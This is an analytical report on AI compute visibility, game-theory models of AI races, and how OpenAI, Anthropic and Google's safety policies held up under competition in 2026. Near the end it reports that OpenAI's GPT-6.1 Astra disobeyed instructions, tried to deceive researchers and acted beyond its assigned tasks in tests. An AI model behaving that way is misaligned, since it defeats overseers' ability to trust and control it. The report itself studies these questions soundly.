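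A supplier's filing can also reveal how much computing power its customer has. SpaceX disclosed that it supplied Anthropic with 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*. More than 220,000 of those were at Colossus 1, so Anthropic was probably renting up to about 105,000 at Colossus 2, or roughly a quarter of the chips there by mid-June. The two companies had signed further deals by October, so that share may have grown.

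### How early a rival finds out

Observation lag is the time between a company changing its plans and its rivals learning of the change. It can be very short for a new data centre, because satellites can show land clearing within weeks. At Abilene, that was more than a year before the first building opened, so rivals had time to respond before the chips were in use.

Rented compute, unlike a new site, may not become visible to rivals until after it has been used. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic used $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. That would be about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter. The amended filing with the figure came out at the beginning of November, so a rival that relied on filings would have learned of chips rented in July about four months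 later, when a training run on those chips might already have finished. The satellite evidence gives much support only to the premise about building new sites.

Some rivals don't have to wait for a filing, because they supply the computing power themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that the three may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs that "could inform their competitive strategies", according to Forlini. A company that rents chips from Google, by contrast, learns little about what Google does with the rest.

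This may be one reason Anthropic leases from other providers, although its stated reason is to depend less on its competitors. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it leases computing power from partners that find the land, arrange the electricity and manage the sites. It has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. If the programme grows as planned, Google and Amazon will see a smaller share of Anthropic's total computing power, and outsiders will depend more on permits and photographs.

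### What stays hidden

Outsiders often can't tell who uses a data centre. Epoch AI marks OpenAI and Microsoft as only "likely" users of Fairwater Atlanta, one of the five largest data centres it tracks. Its *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user, even though Google owns the chips. A map of Epoch's data by AIAIAI.FYI lists no owner for DayOne Nusajaya, a 473-megawatt site in Malaysia, so any AI company that can afford the rent could be using it.

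Rivals have even more difficulty telling what the chips are used for. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to serving customers or to the final training of models it released. OpenAI has far more customers now, so the proportions may have reversed. For Anthropic, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a single sum for the first half of 2026 that combines research and serving customers, so it doesn't show the split either. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch calls even its estimates of each company's total compute "more tentative" than its usual work.

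This gap matters more to the restraint argument than a 40 percent error in estimating a site's power, because a company can speed up its research just by reassigning chips that were serving customers. Customers might notice slower service or tighter limits, as Anthropic's did in spring 2026, but a rise in demand would have the same effects.

Buildings also don't show how heavily the chips are used. Epoch estimates that average power consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. It sometimes uses thermal images from drones, mainly to find out when a site starts operating. A rival could in principle use the same method to see whether a site is busy, but the images wouldn't show whether the heat came from answering customers' questions or from training the next model.

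Small sites are the easiest to miss. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives a threshold of roughly 100 megawatts at full size, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. Some larger buildings are also hard to identify from outside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, but one building can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

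A company can benefit from its small sites without training a model across them. It can serve customers from the small sites and free a large one for training. Someone watching the large site would see no change.

### Whether companies respond to what they see

The clearest example of companies learning from a rival's construction site concerns electricity. xAI built Colossus 1 quickly partly because it brought in mobile gas generators instead of waiting years for a grid connection. Cleanview, which tracks data centre projects, credits xAI with inspiring many other companies to generate power on site. This kind of escalation is a particular problem for the restraint argument, because the other companies learned to build faster by watching a competitor, and faster building shortens the delay that is supposed to give rivals time to respond.

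The growth in spending commitments is weaker evidence. In late 2025 Anthropic told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029, and by September 2026 it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion, though over a longer period. OpenAI raised its own forecast in the same year. The two companies may have been responding to each other. But Anthropic's annual revenue had grown about sevenfold since November 2025, to more than $65 billion, and a company with that many new customers would need more chips even if it had no rivals.

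Amodei explains Anthropic's decisions about how much computing capacity to buy mostly in terms of customers. He said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in, and that it plans for a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. Competitors matter because they would pick up the customers Anthropic couldn't serve. Anthropic limits its purchases because it fears bankruptcy, and rivals' building sites have little to do with that restraint.

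No company is publicly known to have spent longer on safety because it could see that its rivals' next data centres were a year away. The public record therefore leans towards escalation, but it is biased towards what is easy to observe, such as new generators and larger contracts. Satellite images would not show that a company had delayed a release by a month because it felt safe from being overtaken, and its executives would have little reason to tell investors about the delay.

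## What game theory says about seeing a rival's progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential early model of an AI race in which disaster becomes more likely as competing teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This result conflicts with the restraint argument's assumption that companies take more care when they can see each other's progress. Two 2026 models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh are more favorable to the restraint argument, but only if companies learn quickly what their rivals are doing.

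### Why a close rival is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, that it can't change, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

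Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. A follower that goes just below that level wins the race and expects a payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting is therefore better for the follower when

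*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can afford a safety level of at most *D*/*e* before the follower undercuts it. (A lead of *e* or more allows complete safety.)

If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. The follower could win by dropping its own safety level to 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because it already expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if the leader wins. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a level of about 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it expects from losing. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety level can be only 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

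Teams that don't know anyone's capabilities are less willing to cut safety, because they can't tell whether a cut would win them the race. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability affects the result more and cutting safety affects it less.

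| μ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but companies that test their own models every day can't be ignorant of their own capabilities. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns, which show that learning a rival's capability makes disaster less likely in the first row and more likely in the last two rows. The paper's abstract says that information increases the risks, which is a stronger claim than its formulas support.

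The comparison reverses because the danger arises in different kinds of race. When teams keep their capabilities secret, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, two nearly level teams take large risks however strong they are. As μ grows, races between two weak teams become rare faster than close races do.

### How luck changes the result

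In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. Their players are states racing for a dangerous military technology, but the mathematics would be the same for companies. The chance of winning depends on the lead in score and on what they call decisiveness:

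chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead))

Here exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. With a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning. The chance rises to 65 percent with a decisiveness of 6 and to 99 percent with a decisiveness of 50. When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting safety to get slightly ahead.

Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. States compete less when they find they are far apart in capability, but cut safety to win when they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a case with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44. In that case, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

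They illustrate this with history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that it was far behind. The United States built missiles rapidly, and by 1961 it had discovered that it had 40 and the Soviet Union 4. Better information might have prevented that build-up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect. It showed the United States a real and narrow Soviet lead in satellites, so Eisenhower gave priority to the delayed Vanguard satellite programme. The United States launched its first satellite, under a separate Army programme, four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to show how the model works, so they are weak evidence that it is right. (The Cold War gave the United States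 plenty of other reasons to build missiles.)

Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and everyone knows what success requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the range was narrow enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it increased its spending enormously.

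This is a problem for the restraint argument, whose first premise is that a large lead takes much more compute than rivals have. If compute determines capability that predictably, the race may be highly decisive. Two companies with similar amounts of compute would then be in the situation where seeing each other's progress is most dangerous. A partial answer is that AI companies don't race for a single prize. A company whose rival releases a better model can release a better one itself a few months later, so losing any one contest matters less to it than to the states in the model.

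### Stopping when a rival can see it

In both of those models, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to its rival's choice. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that watch each other over time. Both firms advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good.

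The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In this model it depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and it falls to zero once both firms have stopped. A firm whose rival has stopped should therefore continue only while the percentage gain in its future profits exceeds the hazard rate. For example, a month of progress that would raise all its future profits by 5 percent isn't worth a 6 percent chance of losing them.

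Fudenberg and Koh define a stopping point as the first moment at which two equally advanced firms would each want to stop if the other did. They prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither races past this point in any equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing only its own. This is because either firm can stop first at this point, knowing that its rival will see it and stop too.

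In this version of the restraint argument, the firms stop without any contract or regulator, but each must notice quickly when the other stops. Otherwise, the firm that stops first loses ground and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard rate is 1, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1. Because the hazard rate exceeds 0.5, they are past the stopping point from the start. For each unit of current profit, each firm gets a value of 10 if both stop and 1.18 if both race forever. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 0.74.

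In this example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium when news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. This limit is high compared with the average time before racing causes a disaster, which is one unit. It is so high because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much to the firms as racing.

When news is faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they may not stop promptly. Each would rather stop second, because the firm that continues gains ground until it learns that the other has stopped. Both may therefore continue past the stopping point. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is fast, the expected overshoot has an upper limit roughly proportional to the average delay.

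### When faster news makes things worse

So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational and would stop if it saw the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might never stop, whatever it sees. They measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational. Odds of 0.09, or a chance of about 8 percent, count as intermediate trust for some speeds of news. Such low trust can be enough because stopping together is so valuable.

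The table gives the expected value of a firm's four options at this level of trust, calculated from their formulas.

| What the firm does | Average delay of 4 | Average delay of 1 | Average delay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on a date when a rational rival will stop too | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Lets that date pass and stops once it sees the rival has stopped | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stops first and hopes the rival follows | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
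| Races forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

With an average delay of 4, rational firms can agree to stop on a given date, because stopping on time has a higher payoff (1.51) than waiting to check on the rival (1.42). Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because neither firm would stop first without such an agreement.

If the delay is shortened to 1, the agreement no longer holds. A firm that waits will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, so waiting is now worth 1.65. Both firms wait, and neither sees the other stop. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a delay of 0.5, stopping first is worth slightly more than racing (1.20 compared with 1.18), because a rational rival will notice and follow quickly.

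For this level of trust, Fudenberg and Koh put the change for the worse at an average delay of about 2.3 and the change for the better at about 0.56. The improvement is modest. With a delay of 0.5, their result guarantees only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most about 90 percent, whereas with instant news the limit would be about 30 percent.

An executive who doubts a rival's intentions might therefore use better monitoring as a reason to let the rival go first. Nobody has measured how much the real companies trust one another, so it is hard to say whether their trust falls in the range where this happens. But modestly improving what companies can see could do harm if trust does not improve too.

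The model probably overstates how effective stopping is, because it assumes that all danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains as long as the technology exists. Firms then care about how much riskier the next advance would be. They no longer stop because of a severe but constant hazard, since firms that already face a high risk of losing everything have less to protect.

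### Slowing down to the speed of safety work

AI companies can also slow down without stopping, and start again after a pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows both. Each of two firms chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety work, which neither firm controls, advances at a fixed speed *g*, below 1. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means developing at speed *g*. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level of capability that safety work can handle. Above that level, both firms face a common hazard.

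Four other quantities matter. The number *a* measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *b*, which is smaller, measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. The firms discount future profits at a rate of *r*. The hazard rate is *h*, here taken to be constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. (Fudenberg and Koh also let the hazard grow with the distance, and convert it into an equivalent constant rate.)

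Their first theorem divides the possibilities into three regimes. The middle column gives the cutoffs for *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Hazard rate | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

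The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits that both firms get from racing together rather than pacing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, each firm prefers that both race, so they have no reason to coordinate on pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra growth that one firm gets from racing when its rival's behaviour is fixed. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

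Between the cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game, where each paces only if it expects the other to. A firm can support pacing by pacing until its rival stops, then racing forever. That threat works only if the firm can see that its rival has stopped. Faster safety work, a higher hazard and greater patience among the firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

### How long a delay cooperation can survive

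In the last part of the same paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden from its rival for a fixed time, *L*, meant to represent the time between developing a model internally and deploying it. *L* serves as the observation lag, because a firm that speeds up can race for that long before its rival finds out.

By the time the rival notices, the cheating firm has built a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can then race too, but with both firms at full speed, the lead never closes. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more profitable.

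The value of cheating has a part earned while the rival is still pacing and a part earned after it starts to race. While the rival paces, the cheating firm's expected profits, after discounting and the risk of disaster, shrink at a rate of *k* = *r* − *a* + *bg* + *h*. Once the rival races, they shrink at the faster rate *m* = *r* − *a* + *b* + *h*. Adding up the two parts gives

value of cheating = (1 − exp(−*kL*))/*k* + exp(−*kL*)/*m*

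value of pacing = 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

In the middle regime, the firms can sustain pacing as long as cheating is worth no more than pacing. Setting the two values equal and solving for *L* gives the longest lag that pacing can survive:

longest lag = (1/*k*) × ln[(1/*k* − 1/*m*) / (1/*k* − value of pacing)]

The table shows this for two cases. The inputs are illustrative, chosen to make the comparison easy to follow, and are not estimates by Fudenberg and Koh. In the second case, capability work becomes twice as fast while safety work stays at the same speed. Speed 1 always means full speed, so it now represents twice as much progress. Each unit of progress therefore has twice the effect on profits, and safety work advances half as fast as before relative to the maximum.

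| | Original speed | Capability work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *g* | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4, 2, 0.25 |
| *r*, *h* | 3, 0.8 | 3, 1.6 |
| *k* | 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 | 3 − 4 + 0.5 + 1.6 = 1.1 |
| *m* | 3 − 2 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8 | 3 − 4 + 2 + 1.6 = 2.6 |
| Value of pacing | 1/2.5 = 0.4 | 1/2.5 = 0.4 |
| 1/*k* − 1/*m* | 0.0776 | 0.5245 |
| 1/*k* − value of pacing | 0.0348 | 0.5091 |
| Longest lag | 0.35 | 0.03 |

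The longest tolerable lag falls by a factor of about 13, because cheating is worth much more when a firm can get twice as far in the same time. Pacing is worth the same as before, since firms that pace move at the speed of safety work, which hasn't changed.

The second case also makes cooperation easier by doubling the hazard, from 0.8 to 1.6. If the hazard had stayed at 0.8, below the new lower cutoff of 1.5, the firms could not have sustained pacing with any lag, however short. The hazard would have to triple, to 2.4, for the longest lag that sustains pacing to return to 0.32.

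When capability work speeds up, monitoring that was fast enough to support restraint may become too slow, even if the monitoring itself hasn't changed. The result shows only the direction of this effect. These lags can't be read as fractions of a year, because a discount rate of 3 per year would make next year's profits worth only 5 percent of this year's, and no AI company plans that way.

Even a short lag doesn't guarantee pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that with any lag at all, both firms racing is an equilibrium at every level of hazard. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is also an equilibrium, however long the lag.

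They also assume that a hidden model makes no money and poses no danger until its developer deploys it. That is doubtful for AI companies, which use unreleased models in their research. A hidden lead that helps to build the next model would be worth more than the value given by the formula, and the tolerable lag would be shorter still.

### Why the models disagree

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. If the rival is close, a small cut in safety might win the race, and there is no later round in which the rival could retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms interact continuously, so a rival that sees a firm speed up can respond. The sooner the rival sees it, the less the firm gains by speeding up.

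The models also differ in whether players see a rival's capability or its conduct. A company that knows how capable its rival is can work out how little it would take to get ahead. To judge whether slowing down is safe, it can use information about what the rival is doing. Observing capability continuously also lets it infer conduct, because a rival that is deliberately slowing down improves slowly. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* detect cheating this way. A single estimate shows only how capable the rival is at that moment, which is the information that can start a race to the bottom.

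Companies also choose some of what they reveal, and warning about a danger can show rivals what a model is able to do. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it began helping defenders fix them. Rivals also learned from the warning that such a model was possible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that must decide whether to publish evidence of a danger, knowing that its competitor may speed up in response.

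Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from being chased, so they stay silent more often. Paying laboratories to report doesn't fully solve the problem. Over a wide range, doubling what a laboratory gains by reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each warning makes the competitor accelerate, so there is four times as much acceleration overall.

Ding's model still gives a reason to welcome voluntary warnings. If a laboratory's only benefit from reporting is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will report only when that protection outweighs the added danger from a faster rival. A laboratory that also receives outside rewards for reporting may do so even when the added danger is greater.

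There is little evidence that real companies behave this way. Ding notes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### What the models have to assume about chips

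Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Fudenberg and Koh model a stock of chips that takes years to build. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. They find that the effect of more compute on safety depends on how much harder it is to make more capable systems safe.

Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute used for them, and that both companies double the compute they use for each. If the difficulty of making a system safe rises with the square of its performance, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 30 percent. If it rises only with the square root of performance, the odds improve by about 19 percent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similarly mixed result for resources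 in general. Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depending on market size.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, companies can buy as much compute as they want at the going price and already know everything about each other, so there is no construction delay and nothing for rivals to discover. Applying the other models to the restraint argument requires deciding what chips represent in them.

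The simplest way to apply Armstrong and colleagues' model is to treat compute as capability. The lead *D* is then the difference between two companies' compute stocks, which outsiders can partly estimate. But some developers need far more compute than others to reach a given capability, so a company that counted chips could be wrong even about who was ahead. It might cut safety to catch a rival that was behind it, much as the United States built missiles to close a missile gap that didn't exist.

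The compute stock in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes more sense as a limit on speed. A company's actual speed depends on how many of its chips it assigns to developing stronger models. Satellite images can show that the limit has risen, but the firms in the model need to know each other's actual speed. The presence or absence of new data centres doesn't show whether a company is racing or pacing.

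A company that builds a data centre to race ahead gets a head start equal to the time its rival takes to notice and respond, plus or minus any difference in how fast the two companies build. Suppose the first company needs 16 months to build, and its rival notices after three months, starts building immediately and also needs 16 months. The first company then has the extra chips to itself for three months, from month 16 to month 19. The long build time doesn't extend this head start, because it delays both companies equally.

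A rival with spare chips, or the ability to rent them, could respond before the first company's new building opened. The lag would then be effectively zero, and visible construction would give cooperation its best chance. A rival that had to wait four years for a grid connection would face a lag of almost three years, even if it saw the construction almost immediately.

None of this helps when a company speeds up by reassigning chips it already has, because rivals may not notice until it releases the model it trained on them.

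## Whether AI companies kept their safety promises under competition

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published policies on the most severe risks of their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Each policy sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all made some of their safeguards depend on what their competitors do, which makes it harder to check whether the companies kept their promises.

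### The clauses about rivals

OpenAI made its earliest promise about rivals in its Charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals qualified.

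The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works in the opposite direction. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the danger to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of parts of the framework, including this clause.

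Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them. Google wrote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When deciding whether to release a model that criminals could misuse, Google may consider how capable and how well protected other public models are. It reasons that if they are similarly capable and have few protections, the marginal risk of its own release "is likely low". Google does not promise in that passage to announce such a decision or to stay more careful than its rival.

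Marginal risk is the danger a company adds to what others have already created. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a major cyberattack is 2 percent if two companies both guard their models, 10 percent if only one does and 11 percent if neither does. Once one company stops guarding its models, the other adds only one percentage point by doing the same. Under Google's wording, each company could point to the other's weak safeguards to excuse its own. Two companies couldn't both do this under OpenAI's wording, because each would have to be more careful than the other.

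Anthropic had originally promised more than either. Its first policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaced its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the pause applied if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed that promise. Anthropic turned its strictest standards into recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement relayed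 by Firstpost, the company also blamed weak regulation.

Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because of what it expected rivals to do, and the same kind of expectation can lead both players in an assurance game to cut safety. Rivals' data centres were at least as visible in February 2026 as when Anthropic made the promise, so visibility was not enough to sustain it.

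### What Anthropic still promises

The new policy contains some conditional promises to delay for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
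| It has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival is close and careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No delay |

The last row is what the other two leave uncovered. It is also the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can afford fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. (Anthropic separately promises a significant effort to copy a rival's better protection if this costs no more than it cost the rival, but it doesn't promise to delay a model for it.)

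Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in. Estimates of rivals' compute could help a little with the first row, since a company with very few chips is unlikely to be close. They can't help with the second row, because a data centre looks the same from above whether or not its models are well guarded.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no company's safety promises were worth anything. It seems fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew a promise, because it had always said the policy could change. But a rival deciding whether to hold back can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it looks like a disadvantage.

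On November 18, three weeks after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers cited the February decision to drop the promise to pause, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the center's newsletter *AISN #86*.

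In its February policy, Anthropic answers the charge about pausing by arguing that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. The charge of racing is harder to settle, because a company can sincerely believe both that a technology is dangerous and that it would be worse for someone else to build it first. Some of the statement's signers want AI to develop faster and others want it to slow down, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of any particular failing.

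### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI's written promise was weaker than Anthropic's original one, but OpenAI has the clearest record of holding back in 2026. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

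Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of other Astra tasks, but some training continued in environments that met new security requirements. OpenAI did not say whether these requirements were the safeguards the framework had called for, so it is unclear whether the company fully kept its promise.

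This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. At that rate, a company running models on 100,000 chips would need 20,000 more to monitor them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had also hurt its competitive position. This counts somewhat against the idea that companies lose little by being cautious when compute is visible, though a company that wants credit for restraint has reason to emphasise what it lost.

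OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, no more than five weeks after the August 7 announcement. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

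OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that competition doesn't always override safety. The company gave up a stronger product shortly before its planned launch, and may not have been obliged to, since the 2025 framework listed deception only as a subject for further research. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives the company credit but finds it worrying that the choice was OpenAI's to make. A private company with that choice could also decide to release a dangerous model.

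OpenAI's sacrifice was smaller than it first appears. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI had launched two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. OpenAI was also short of compute, and earlier in September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that can't serve all its existing customers loses less by withholding a model that would attract new ones.

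OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and Anthropic announced voluntary delays of its own. Outsiders can't easily check how much these measures delay releases, because they don't know when the companies would otherwise have released their models.

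### How long companies test

The time a company allows for safety tests would be a more direct measure of whether it cuts corners. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. This could reflect either a race to the bottom or more efficient testing.

The policies show companies adapting their tests to faster releases. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it was deploying better models "more often than ever" and therefore needed tests that could keep up. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and its internal safety group can request slower investigations by experts. The framework's main text sets no minimum time for the tests or the investigations. Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment every three months until October 2024, when it changed the requirement to every six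 months or after a fourfold increase in effective compute. It found that the three-month interval had made its teams put frequency first. Since February 2026 it has promised a full risk report every three to six months, with a shorter discussion if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

The evidence for 2026 is mixed. OpenAI added safety work during training, which it had previously monitored less, and cancelled a release because of test results. But companies don't publish comparable figures for how many days they spend testing each model, so it is impossible to tell whether the earlier trend has reversed.

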